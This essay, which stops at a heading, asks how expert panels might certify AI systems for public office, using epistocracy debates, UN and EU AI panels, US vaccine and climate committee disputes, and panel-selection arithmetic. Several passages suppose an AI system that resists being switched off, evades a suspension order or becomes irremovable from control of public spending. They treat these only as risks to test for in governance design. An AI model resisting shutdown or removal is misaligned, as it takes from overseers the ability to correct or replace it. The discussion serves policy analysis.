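Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, avoids the expert/boss fallacy, which infers a right to rule from superior knowledge. He argues instead that incompetence should disqualify people from ruling. He imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, another that believes in bizarre conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts a man for being a Muslim. Brennan thinks it would be unjust to enforce their verdicts, or any other high-stakes decision made in such ways, including the result of an election. He would therefore let only competent citizens vote, perhaps after an exam. He concedes that reasonable people could object to any such exam, but thinks using one would be less unjust than rule by incompetent voters.

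Brennan's principle is a good argument for requiring a certificate. A law could forbid officials to use any uncertified AI system, while leaving open whether they should use AI at all. But Brennan also requires competence in each decision. A jury's record of sound verdicts doesn't excuse an irrational one. Suppose an AI system decides 97% of benefit appeals correctly but rejects one woman's claim because of a stray phrase in her letter. She can object that nobody has competently considered her case, and the system's accuracy in other cases doesn't answer that objection. She needs a way to appeal, whatever the certificate covers.

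A further, practical reason to doubt that the best decision-maker should always decide is that people may not cooperate with it. Suppose an AI's flood plan would save 100 homes if every household followed it, while the town council's plan would save only 80. If 60% of households follow the AI's plan and 90% follow the council's, and the benefits fall in proportion, the AI's plan saves 60 homes and the council's saves 72. The council's plan could save more homes even if everyone knew the AI was the better planner, because people often work harder on plans they helped to make.

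### Recognising an expert

Viehoff also rejects epistocracy, but without relying on Estlund's test. He argues that an expert's authority over someone has to compensate for that person's poor judgement, which it can't do if the person is just as bad at recognising experts.

Suppose a citizen gives the right answer to 70% of tax questions. A real expert is right 90% of the time and an impostor 40%. If she picks the real expert with probability q, her chance of getting the right answer is

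0.9q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.5q

This is better than 0.7 only if q is above 0.6. If she does no better than a coin toss at telling the two apart, she should trust her own judgement. A certificate helps her only if it raises q, which it will do only if the panel is good and she can tell that it is.

People can often recognise skills that they don't have. Someone who can't make shoes can tell whether a pair fits, and two people who disagree about medicine may still agree that one doctor's patients recover more often. Viehoff argues that moral expertise is different because people can check someone's past moral judgements only by comparing them with their own. Citizens with different values would therefore pick different experts, and no expert would have authority over the whole country. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims to rule because of expertise, since laws depend on moral judgements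 about what matters most.

Citizens might instead obey anyone who carries a recognisable mark, without knowing why the mark is a sign of expertise. Children do something like this when they obey their parents. Viehoff thinks this would fail in politics, because people who want power would acquire the mark without the expertise, and citizens who didn't understand the mark could not tell that it no longer indicated expertise. A certificate could easily become such a mark. If a certificate brings power, an AI company has a strong reason to train its system to pass the panel's tests, whether or not this makes the system fit to govern.

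Viehoff still allows expertise to matter in choosing who fills an office whose authority has another source. If a country needs a single office to set its flood defences, citizens may have good reason to follow whoever holds it, simply because they need to coordinate. They then benefit from a better office-holder even if they can't tell how good she is. This doesn't give the best expert a right to the office. Viehoff adds that people who write long-lasting rules should be wary of fixing the qualifications for office, because the skills needed in thirty years may differ from those needed now.

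The most promising role for a certifying panel is to help a legislature choose an AI system to do the work of an office. The legislature would first create the office, limit its powers and decide whether an AI system could do the work. The office would keep its authority if the legislature later chose another system or a person. In Albania, the Constitutional Court's ruling would apparently prevent Diella from holding the office itself.

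### Rule by experts in one field

Anne Jeffrey's *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion* defends a more modest kind of expert rule. In a limited epistocracy, specialised institutions would have binding authority, based on their knowledge, within fields such as medicine or climate science. Their orders would take effect without an elected official's approval. Jeffrey thinks this avoids the quarrel over who counts as a political expert, because these fields already have their own standards for recognising experts, and the public largely trusts them.

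One of Jeffrey's examples is the response to Hurricane Katrina, which devastated New Orleans in 2005. Critics blamed the governor and the mayor for delay, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency for acting slowly under a director with too little experience. Jeffrey imagines merging the agency with the National Weather Service, so that its emergency powers would begin as soon as forecasters determined that there was an emergency, with no need to wait for a politician.

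Her real-world examples are less convincing. She suggests that the World Trade Organization had authority to rule on the European Union's ban on seal products because it was the expert body, but its power to settle such disputes comes from a treaty its members accepted. She acknowledges a similar problem with American agencies, whose authority seems to come from the president and Congress.

Jeffrey worries most about political inclusion. If citizens have to believe an institution about the facts and also obey its orders, they may have no reasonable way to challenge it. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in Liberia, some people kept to traditional healing and burial practices against the government's instructions. Epidemiologists knew much more about how the virus spread, but that didn't make them experts on how to weigh health against religious duty. Jeffrey proposes that expert institutions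 give people several ways to comply, suited to different values. She recognises that the options can be unfair. If people must either evacuate or pay a fine, those who stay for religious reasons have to pay, and some can't afford to.

Jeffrey's institutions need a subject that isn't mainly political and a profession that agrees on who its experts are. The question of who should govern hardly meets either condition, since it is highly political and no profession has agreed standards for answering it. A narrower question, such as whether a system obeys a suspension order, might qualify once researchers agree on how to test it.

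Jeffrey's idea of offering options is useful in deciding how far an AI's authority should go. A benefits agency could let each claimant choose between the AI system and a human official, perhaps with a longer wait for the official. But nobody can offer each citizen a choice of defence policy or central bank. The further an AI's authority extends into decisions that a country has to make once for everyone, the less this safeguard can protect people who don't trust the AI.

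### Two transfers of authority

A panel's certificate could give an AI a right to rule only if authority passed from the public to the panel and then from the panel's finding to the AI. Either transfer can fail even if the other does not.

The public might accept the panel's judgment and still refuse to appoint the AI it certifies. Citizens who believe a report that an AI would run their courts well could still prefer human judges, because they want someone who can be ashamed of a bad decision or whom voters can hold responsible.

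The opposite can happen when a law makes the appointment automatic. Parliament might decree that any system the panel certifies will take over benefit appeals the following month. The system would have legal authority even if half the country thought the panel was incompetent or corrupt. Those people would have no reason to believe the system was fit, although they might still have a duty to obey a law that Parliament had properly made and could repeal.

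Under automatic appointment, the panel's unelected members would also be choosing who exercises public power. The charge of technocracy is much fairer against this arrangement than against an advisory report. It is fairer still if the panel must also decide how many wrongful refusals are acceptable, because it would then both set the standard for office and fill it.

### Who certifies the certifier

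A citizen who can't judge an AI system probably can't judge the panel either. If the government appointed a second panel to vouch for the first, somebody would have to vouch for the second. Viehoff briefly considers finding experts through other experts' referrals and thinks this runs into the same difficulties. *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022) argues that epistocracy can't be put into practice because nobody has a way to identify the politically competent.

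Governments usually end the regress by passing a law. Americans don't need to certify the FDA's scientists before the agency can approve a drug, because Congress gave it that power. This works because Congress's authority doesn't depend on knowing more about drugs than the agency does. Constitutions may limit how much power a legislature can delegate, but within those limits a statute is enough to give a panel authority. It doesn't show that the panel is competent, since a legislature can lawfully create an incompetent one.

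A track record is better evidence of competence. If a panel has certified many systems and they have worked well, people can trust it without understanding its methods, much as they trust a good shoemaker. But they need a lot of cases. If 1% of the systems a panel certifies are unfit, the chance of seeing no failures among n certified systems is 0.99ⁿ, assuming the cases are independent and every failure comes to light. This chance doesn't fall below 5% until n reaches 299. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 0.1% of certified systems are unfit takes about 3,000 certificates without a failure.

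A panel could build a track record by certifying systems that sort invoices or rank bids, but that record would be weak evidence of its ability to judge a system that might resist removal. There might be no chance to correct the first failure of such a system. The record would also omit wrongful refusals, because nobody finds out whether a system that was never used would have worked. Where fitness depends on values, people with different values would disagree about which certificates were mistakes.

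The public could also ratify the panel or its verdict in a referendum. This would give the system a democratic mandate, which no number of successful tests can provide. Brennan would object that ignorant voters have no right to impose a ruler on everyone else. His objection is hard to dismiss here because most voters would know very little about the system beyond what the panel had told them. On Estlund's view, the vote doesn't need to be the most accurate method, but it does need some tendency to produce good decisions. That would require at least a campaign in which critics could examine the panel's evidence and publicise its weaknesses.

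Ratification also has to be repeatable. If a majority voted in 2027 to give an irremovable AI permanent control of public spending, people who were children then would live as adults under a ruler they had no say in choosing. If voters could remove the AI, each new election would renew or end its mandate.

These methods work best together. A statute can establish the panel's power, a record can give people reason to trust its findings, and repeated votes can keep the final decision with the public. But none of them lets an ordinary voter check whether the panel is right about a new and more powerful kind of AI system.

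### Consensus and public support

The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* makes scientific and public approval separate conditions for lifting its proposed ban on developing superintelligence. It requires both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the statement, and more than 70,000 people have signed it.

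The word "and" means that the prohibition would stay if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public didn't want it, or if the public was enthusiastic but scientists didn't agree that it was safe. The statement therefore avoids the expert/boss fallacy, since scientists alone could not authorise anyone to go ahead. It also prevents a popular vote from lifting the prohibition despite a serious technical danger.

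Turning this into law would be hard, because the statement leaves open details that would decide who held the veto. These include which scientists count, how broad a consensus has to be and who would announce it. "Strong public buy-in" could mean 55% in an American opinion poll or majorities in most of the world's countries.

A deeper problem is that the statement would prohibit the development of superintelligence, so scientists would have to agree that it was safe before anyone had built it. Drug regulators, by contrast, can test a drug that already exists, first in a few people and then in more. Scientists could study weaker AI systems, but superintelligence would matter because it could do things that those systems couldn't. If the only convincing evidence would come from building it, the prohibition could never end.

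Supporters can reasonably reply that engineers often judge a design before anyone builds it, and that people who can't yet show a dangerous project to be safe should wait. A short public statement can also set a goal and leave the definitions to legislators. But engineers can approve a bridge on paper because they have well-tested theories of how bridges behave, and scientists have no comparable theories for superintelligence. For now, the demand for consensus works as a ban with no known end date, which some signatories may want.

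As with OpenAI's capability thresholds, meeting both conditions would permit building a system but not putting it in charge. An electorate could want superintelligence for medical research but refuse to let it make any laws.

### Overreach at the United Nations

A panel can be accused of overreach even when it has no power to certify anything. On 12 February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts, recommended by the secretary-general, to its new scientific panel on AI. The panel is to publish an annual report assessing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and a related forum for governments a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The US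 representative, Lauren Lovelace, said that AI governance was not for the UN "to dictate", according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members cast no recorded vote. Ukraine supported the panel itself but objected to an expert nominated by Russia, citing a possible conflict of interest.

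Supporters of the panel gave different reasons for trusting it. Spain's representative, speaking also for Costa Rica, said no state alone could build the necessary rules for AI. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, regretted the vote and stressed these countries' right to help shape AI governance. In its own text of the speech, the Group of 77 (2026) also asked for selection on merit, with regional and academic diversity. China wanted the panel to make building countries' capacities a core issue. The European Union said the panel's legitimacy would depend on its scientific excellence and independence. Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

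The American complaint overstated the power of this panel, which can't regulate a company or stop a government from using AI. Its reports don't reduce any country's sovereignty. But the complaint would be much stronger against a UN panel whose certificate decided which systems governments could use. The 117 to 2 vote, with the United States opposed, shows broad support among governments, but it doesn't establish authority over American citizens, or even over the citizens of the 117 states, some of which are not democracies. A binding international certificate would need a treaty or national laws to give it force in each country.

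Even a long-established panel can lose a government's support. The United States also withdrew from the IPCC in 2026, almost four decades after the UN set it up. Later that year President Donald Trump wrote that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science. Yandell (2026) explains in *Trump Incorrectly Claims ‘Extreme’ Climate Science Was ‘Debunked’* that this never happened. Trump had most likely distorted a new set of emissions scenarios that other scientists had proposed. A politician could misreport an AI panel's verdict just as easily.

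Giving governments a say in the IPCC helps it gain their acceptance, but it also lets those that remain delay its work. In October 2026, at a meeting in Ethiopia, they failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when to publish its next major reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). In a certifying panel, the effect of a deadlock would depend on how legislators wrote the law. If every system needed a certificate to take office, governments could block a good one by never agreeing on when the panel should report. The same delay would let a bad system take office if the law allowed systems in unless the panel objected in time.

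## Who chooses the panelists

A government can influence a panel more easily by choosing its members than by delaying its work. The choice is also harder to object to, because the members can do honest work and still reach the verdict the government expected. Parliament could write a very precise charge for its benefit appeals system, but seven experts would still have to judge whether the system had a better than 90% chance of staying within its limits. Good experts would disagree about that, so whoever chose the seven would partly determine the answer.

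### Five routes to a seat

Governments and approved observer organisations nominate scientists for the IPCC's reports. Members of the IPCC's bureau, 34 scientists elected by the governments, then pick authors from the nominees. In 2025 they chose 664 authors and editors for the next main reports from 3,771 nominees. Because the bureau members make the final choice, no government can fill a chapter with its own people.

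But diplomacy affects who gets onto the bureau. In 2002 the United States backed Rajendra Pachauri against the IPCC's chairman, the atmospheric chemist Robert Watson, after the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House whether it could have Watson replaced. The governments elected Pachauri by 76 votes to 49. A government can also decline to nominate anyone, as the United States did in 2025. A group of US universities with observer status nominated American scientists instead.

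The FDA handles almost all of the selection itself. It invites nominations, appoints members for up to four years, and can add temporary voting members for a single meeting. This makes it easy to find people with the right expertise, such as someone who has treated the rare muscle disease a meeting is about. But the agency also writes the questions and makes the final decision, so it could choose people who will give the answers it wants. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law covering most committees that advise the US government, is meant to prevent this by requiring a fair balance of viewpoints.

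The National Academies pick their own committees and give a study's sponsor no say in the choice. They publish the proposed names with short biographies and normally give the public 20 days to comment. During that time, anyone can point out that a proposed member has prejudged the question or that a speciality is missing. But the Academies don't have to act on the comments, and an institution that picks its own committees may keep choosing people it already knows. It could easily overlook an AI researcher who left a university for a small testing organisation.

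The UN chose its AI panel through an open call followed by a political vote. More than 2,600 people applied after the secretary-general, António Guterres, invited candidates in October 2025. He announced a slate of 40 on 4 February 2026, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, and the General Assembly appointed all of them eight days later for three-year terms. The open call reached people whom no government would have put forward. Because one official drew up the slate, he could balance regions and fields, which would be hard if 193 governments each pushed a candidate. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with no more than two from any one country, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*.

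However, the Assembly voted on the slate as a whole. Ukraine objected only to the Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank. The Ukrainian representative cited his close links with Russian institutions, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Because there was no separate vote on Neznamov, Ukraine abstained on all 40 nominees, and he took his seat. Voting on a slate stops governments from rejecting individual scientists for political reasons, but it would also let through a nominee with serious conflicts of interest alongside 39 good ones.

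The European Union has a panel to advise the regulators who enforce its AI Act and to alert them to serious risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, chose the 60 members for renewable two-year terms, under quotas. Each participating country should have between one and three members, and at least 80% of the panel must come from the EU or from associated states such as Norway and Switzerland. The quotas stop a few large countries with famous universities from taking most of the seats, but they could also exclude a better-qualified candidate because of nationality.

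### Did Europe's quotas cost competence?

Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, feared that they would. Before the Commission announced its choice, he wrote in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that the quotas arose because the Commission needed the member states' approval for the rules setting up the panel, and the member states used this to demand guaranteed seats.

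Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have someone ready to advise on the most advanced AI. He wrote that earlier European expert groups had been full of AI generalists, with mixed results. He wanted people who had tested AI models independently of the companies that built them, including some in their twenties and thirties. He also pointed out that the rules required the Commission to take an expert from each country only if a candidate met the criteria and the panel as a whole still covered the necessary fields.

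The final list gives some idea of how much the quotas could have restricted the choice of experts. All 27 EU states got a seat, so the Commission never used the exception that let it leave a country out. But the 80% rule probably kept nobody out, because it required only 48 of the 60 members to come from the EU and its associated states, and 50 did.

The guarantee of one seat per country could have mattered more. Fourteen EU states have exactly one member, so at most 14 of the 60 seats went to people who would not have been selected without it. The true number is probably lower, because one of the 14 is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland, whom the members nominated as their chair and who would probably have been selected anyway. The maximum of three per country may also have excluded strong candidates from the seven countries that reached it, which include France and Germany. Finding out how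 many would require the Commission's ranking of all applicants.

Zenner got some of what he wanted. The members include Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, who both run organisations that test AI models. Nationality quotas are less restrictive than they look, because experts move between countries. On the UN panel, the members listed for Iran, Latvia, Senegal and Saint Kitts and Nevis all teach at American universities. This mobility makes it easier to find a qualified person for each seat, but that person may know little about how public offices work in the country she is listed for.

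A panel of 60 can function well with a few weak members, particularly if small groups with the right skills do most of the work. But on a certifying panel of seven, one weak member has a seventh of the votes. National quotas would be hard to justify on a panel that small, unless each country could accept or reject the certificate for itself.

### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends who in the United States should receive which vaccines. On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing opponent of vaccines, dismissed all 17 of its members, saying the committee was "plagued with persistent conflicts" of interest (AJMC, 2026). He named the first replacements two days later and added more in September and January. He also removed medical associations from the working groups that prepare the committee's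 votes, calling the associations special interest groups.

The new members soon changed the committee's advice. In June they voted that flu vaccine makers should stop using thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury. In September they stopped routinely recommending COVID-19 vaccines and left the decision to each patient and their doctor. In December they voted 8 to 3 to let parents decide on hepatitis B vaccination when the mother tests negative for the virus. The CDC adopted all three changes. In January 2026 the agency, which is part of Kennedy's department, cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee, even though Kennedy had chosen its members himself.

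The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had already sued. On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy suspended 13 of the appointments, all the new committee's votes and the January cuts while the case continued. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Murphy (2026) found that the new committee probably broke the law requiring it to be fairly balanced. Choosing members had historically taken about two years. Officials asked dozens of organisations for candidates, collected letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest forms, and had a steering committee examine the applicants. Kennedy's selection took less than four months, even by the most generous estimate, and involved little outreach.

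The government argued that all the new members had advanced degrees and a wide range of clinical and research experience. Murphy accepted that many were experts in their own fields, which included psychiatry, emergency medicine and heart disease in children. But he thought a committee on vaccines needed people who knew about vaccines, and only six of the 15 members appeared to have any meaningful experience with them. His findings were provisional, because the government had given him little information about the members beyond the short biographies on the committee's website.

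The government asked Murphy to suspend only as many members as needed to balance the committee. He refused, because a court that picked which members to suspend would in effect be choosing the committee. He suspended all 13 members whose appointments the medical groups had challenged and left Kennedy free to appoint a lawful committee. Two members appointed in late February kept their seats, but the 17 members Kennedy had dismissed were not reinstated.

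On appeal, the government defended only the appointments, not the votes or the January cuts. Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture" of the national immunisation system. At a hearing on 6 October, Zorn said the committee could not meet because the court might block any new members too. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, reports that some of the appeal judges were sympathetic. Chief Judge David Barron said Murphy had not explained why he had the legal authority to block the appointees.

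Georgetown Law's record of the filings, *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v Kennedy et al*, listed no decision on the appeal by late October. The committee had not met since the March ruling. Meanwhile, the FDA had approved a new flu vaccine that tested well in older adults, but the CDC's work on vaccine recommendations had stopped, according to Stobbe's *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (2026).

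Kennedy also rewrote the committee's charter, including the qualifications for membership. The old charter required expertise in areas such as vaccine use, research or safety, and Murphy had judged the new members by that requirement. The health department said the new version clarified the committee's role and preserved its mission. A lawyer for the paediatricians called it an attempt to make things look better on paper, according to CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*. According to CIDRAP's *After revising charter, HHS seeks nominees for its National Vaccine Advisory Committee*, the department also revised the charter of a second vaccine committee, urging its members to consider "alternatives" to vaccination such as a healthy lifestyle, and sought new nominees a month later.

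Rewriting a panel's charter may be more effective than dismissing its members. If the person who appoints the members can also lower the required qualifications, a court has much less basis for judging the appointments.

### Two panels on greenhouse gases

In spring 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked five people to review the effects of greenhouse gases on the American climate. John Christy and Roy Spencer were atmospheric scientists at the University of Alabama in Huntsville who had built a well-known satellite record of temperatures. Judith Curry was a climatologist, Steven Koonin a physicist and former energy official, and Ross McKitrick an economist. They concluded in their July report that warming caused by carbon dioxide seemed to do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive efforts to cut emissions might do more harm than good.

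The Environmental Protection Agency immediately cited the report when it proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars.

The National Academies began their own study in August and paid for it themselves. Shirley Tilghman, a molecular biologist and former president of Princeton University, chaired a larger committee that included specialists in climate, public health and engineering. In September the committee reported that the 2009 finding was accurate and still held, and that the evidence of present and future harm was beyond scientific dispute.

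Both groups included accomplished scientists and drew on published research. Wright wrote in a foreword that he had exerted no control over his authors' conclusions. That may well be true, but he had little need to control them, because all five had publicly questioned mainstream views on climate change for years. Anyone who followed the subject could have guessed the general direction of their report.

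Some Republicans in Congress similarly accused the Academies' committee of partisan bias. An institution that chooses both the question and the committee deserves some suspicion. But the committee's findings matched those of the IPCC and most published research, and it went through the Academies' usual public comment and outside review. Wright's group worked privately until it had a report to publish. More than 85 scientists then wrote a critique of over 400 pages, arguing that the report misrepresented much of the research.

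Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued over how Wright had set up his group. He dissolved it in September. On 30 January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the Energy Department had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act because the group had not met openly and its membership was not balanced. Young did not decide whether the report was correct. The Environmental Protection Agency repealed the 2009 finding two weeks later, relying mainly on its interpretation of the law.

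Young's ruling came six months after the report, and Murphy's came nine months after the dismissals. Courts can still undo a vaccine recommendation after that long, although some children will have missed a vaccine. If a badly chosen panel certified an AI system to run a country's public spending, the system might be in charge for most of a year before a judge reviewed how the panel's members were chosen.

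### Telling who is an expert

Most people who saw the two climate reports could not check the physics. The philosopher Alvin Goldman described their problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Two people who both claim to be experts contradict each other, and a novice in the subject has to decide which one to believe. Goldman considered five kinds of evidence she might use.

She can listen to the two experts argue. She won't understand the technical claims, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other changes the subject. This is fairly weak evidence, since a quick and confident debater may still be wrong. She can also count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman warns that these experts add evidence only if they have thought about the question with some independence, so a thousand followers who believe whatever a guru tells them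 add nothing to his opinion.

A novice choosing between two experts can find out what other experts think of them, which includes looking at their degrees, prizes and posts. She can also look for interests and biases. Their track records may be the most useful evidence, and she can check some of them without expertise. For example, she can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day even if she couldn't have calculated the date herself.

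Murphy, a novice about vaccines, relied mainly on credentials. He compared each member's posts and publications with the charter, and took a definition of "expertise" from a legal dictionary. One member, a professor of operations management, had published two papers that discussed vaccines, both very recently. Another had worked on the technology behind mRNA vaccines more than thirty years earlier. Murphy thought that neither record showed current expertise in vaccines. A layperson can apply tests like these quite well, but they would not have helped much with Wright's climate group, since several of its members had long publication records in climate science. To judge that group, a novice would have to rely more on how many independent scientists disagreed with its members.

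Goldman's tests work less well for AI. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Bengio and Hinton have warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, while LeCun has dismissed the idea, so a novice can't use the prize to decide which of them to believe. Counting how many experts agree is risky because a few companies publish much of the evidence about the strongest models, and researchers who have all read the same company report may not have independent opinions. Many of the best-informed people also have ties to those companies.

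An individual expert's track record has the same gap as a whole panel's. A researcher may have correctly forecast what AI systems would be able to do, but nobody has a record of predicting whether a system in charge of a ministry would accept being removed.

### Which disciplines count

Before a novice can compare two experts, somebody has to decide what they should be experts in. The old vaccine charter could specify the required expertise in one sentence because people in the field broadly agreed on it. AI researchers don't agree on what expertise is needed. Those who build the models and political scientists may regard each other as amateurs, with the political scientists objecting when model builders discuss government.

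The two AI panels draw on different kinds of expertise. The Commission asked mainly for technical skills, such as evaluating models' capabilities, assessing risks, protecting companies against hackers and measuring computing power. The UN panel has many computer scientists but also includes the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, an expert on children's rights and a physician. Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, is one of its co-chairs. These choices suit the panels' purposes, since the EU panel helps to enforce a technical law and the UN panel is supposed to describe AI's effects on society. Bengio is the only person on both.

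A panel certifying the benefit appeals system would need several of these skills. Statisticians could design the test on 2,000 past appeals, and security researchers could look for ways to make the system evade a suspension. Tribunal judges would know which legal mistakes matter, and claimants' advisers would know which ones never reach a tribunal. It's less clear whether an economist or a philosopher should have a vote. If the charge has already settled the value questions, a philosopher has less to contribute, though they might notice value judgements the others missed.

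The choice of disciplines can also change the verdict. People who build AI systems may be more confident in them than people who study how the systems fail. An appointing authority could therefore get the verdict it wanted by deciding who counts as qualified, without asking any candidate's opinion.

### Seven seats and sixty experts

Suppose that 60 people are qualified to judge a system, and that after seeing the evidence 20 of them would certify it and 40 would refuse. A panel of seven decides by majority. If a lottery fills the seats, the chance that at least four members would certify is

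P = Σ C(20, k) × C(40, 7 − k) / C(60, 7), summed over k = 4, 5, 6, 7

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. There are 386,206,920 possible panels, and 61,589,640 of them have a certifying majority, so P is about 0.16. Roughly one random panel in six would certify a system that two-thirds of the experts would refuse.

An appointer who knows the experts' views can make that certain by naming four of the 20 and three of the system's best-known critics. The panel will look balanced, but it will certify the system by 4 votes to 3.

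He doesn't need perfect knowledge of the experts' views, which he can estimate from their papers and interviews. If he picks seven people and has an independent 80% chance of being right about each, he gets his majority about 97% of the time.

The definition of "qualified" matters just as much. Suppose that 30 of the 60 build AI systems and 30 study their failures, and that 15 of the builders would certify but only five of the others would. In an unrigged lottery, the chance of a certifying majority is exactly one half if only builders are eligible, but about 0.6% if only people who study failures are.

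These figures don't show whether the 20 who would certify or the 40 who would refuse are right. If the 20 are right, the random panel usually refuses wrongly. But if a minister gets a certificate by choosing the panel, he or she has hidden from everyone who relies on the certificate that two-thirds of the qualified people would refuse.

### Limiting the appointer

Selection by lot is the simplest protection against an appointer who stacks the panel, but a small random panel may lack an essential skill. If only six of the 60 candidates know how to test whether an AI resists being switched off, a random panel of seven will include none of them about 46% of the time. Reserving seats for particular skills and filling each one by lot would solve this, but somebody would then have to choose the skills. Good candidates may also refuse to serve, and if the busiest or most cautious people refuse most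 often, the panel is no longer a random sample.

Another method is to let opposing sides nominate members, as companies often do in commercial arbitration. The developer and an opponent of certification might each choose three of the seven members, with the last chosen by lot. In the example, each side would pick three people who agreed with it, leaving 54 experts, 17 of whom would certify. The system would then have about a 31% chance of passing, which is close to the one-third of experts who support it, but the randomly drawn member would decide the case.

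The main advantage of opposing nominations is that each side can make sure someone on the panel understands its best arguments. Neither Wright's five authors nor Kennedy's new committee gave people who disagreed with the secretary that assurance. But the method needs two identifiable sides. A developer speaks for its own product, while millions of future claimants have no obvious representative. A legislature could give that role to a public advocate or an association of claimants, which would then have a great deal of influence.

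Fixed terms address the separate problem of a new government replacing members whose advice it dislikes. If 17 members serve four-year terms that expire at an even rate, about four seats open each year, and a new minister needs roughly two years to appoint a majority of nine. Kennedy's department complained about this delay when it announced the dismissals. The previous administration had appointed 13 of the 17 members in 2024, so without the dismissals the new administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028.

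That complaint deserves some sympathy, because voters had chosen a new government and an outgoing one shouldn't be able to fill a committee for the next four years. Spreading appointments evenly would prevent this. With eight-year terms, replacing a majority would take a little over four years, longer than one presidential term. But AI changes a lot in eight years. A member who began a term in December 2018 would serve until December 2026, despite having been chosen before OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that could write a few plausible paragraphs.

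Terms offer little protection if the appointing authority can dismiss members at will, as Kennedy did with the 17. A rule allowing dismissal only for cause would require a stated reason, such as misconduct or an undeclared conflict of interest, and an independent body to check it. Kennedy cited conflicts of interest, and under such a rule he would have had to prove the accusation separately against each member. The rule would also make it harder to remove mediocre members or those whose knowledge was out of date. In the United States, it might also conflict with the president's constitutional powers over officials.

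A legislature could combine these methods. Learned societies and claimants' groups could compile the list of qualified people, a public lottery could fill seats reserved for each skill, and members could serve staggered four-year terms and be dismissed only for cause. The statute would have to set the qualifications, because a minister who could rewrite them could have a different list drawn up.

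## Ties between panelists and AI developers

A public lottery could still give a seat to someone who works for the developer of the system being assessed. If she owned $200,000 of the company's shares and a certificate would raise their price by 10%, certifying the system would earn her $20,000. She would have a conflict of interest, meaning a private interest that could affect a judgement she makes on other people's behalf. The conflict exists even if she would have voted the same way without the shares, because the people relying on her cannot know that.

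Most panels screen their members for conflicts of interest. Members disclose their interests, and officials then decide whether to exclude a member, grant a waiver that lets her take part despite the conflict, or ask her to sit out the affected part of the work (a recusal). The FDA's advisers fill in a confidential financial form before each meeting. The agency can waive a conflict that is current or ended in the previous 12 months if it can't easily find the same expertise elsewhere, according to an investigation by the journal Science (2018).

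Recusal works well when a panel's work divides into parts. The *2016 AHA/ACC Guideline on the Management of Patients* (Gerhard-Herman, Gornik and colleagues, 2016) advises American doctors on diseased leg arteries and includes a table of its authors' ties and the sections on which they did not vote. Heather Gornik, the vice-chair, had an ownership interest in two medical companies and research ties to two more, and she did not vote on six sections. A panel certifying the benefit appeals system couldn't copy this easily, because it must give one probability for the whole system. A panelist with a stake in the developer has a stake in that number, so recusing her would amount to leaving her off the panel.

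### Salaries, shares, grants and theories

Employment by a developer creates the most obvious conflict, since a panelist who votes against her employer's product may damage her career. A panelist who owns shares in the developer has a direct financial stake in the verdict, but she can sell them before joining the panel. Research funding is harder to judge because the money may go to a university rather than to the panelist, yet still pay for her staff and the studies that build her reputation.

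A panelist's past employment can matter for years. *Requesting conflicts of interest declarations from the European Medicines Agency* describes a member of the agency's medicines committee who had worked on two schizophrenia drugs for the company Lundbeck less than three years earlier. Lundbeck was one of the companies that commented on the agency's schizophrenia guideline. A former employee of an AI company may also have kept her shares and so still have a financial interest in the company.

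Some conflicts of interest are intellectual rather than financial, as when a panel judges a member's own theory or method. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* cites a warning that researchers who have staked their careers on a theory will probably resist the conclusion that their whole field has found nothing. Similarly, the inventor of a test for whether AI systems accept being switched off would find it hard to vote that the test is worthless.

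A panelist can't dispose of a theory the way she could sell shares. A panel that excluded everyone with a strong view would lose most of the people who have thought hard about the question, so it is usually better to include people with opposing views. The FDA seems to have moved in the opposite direction. In Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025), a researcher who studies the FDA's committees says that the current administration has cancelled nearly all their meetings. It has instead convened ad hoc panels on its favourite topics, with apparent intellectual conflicts.

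### What financial ties did to FDA votes

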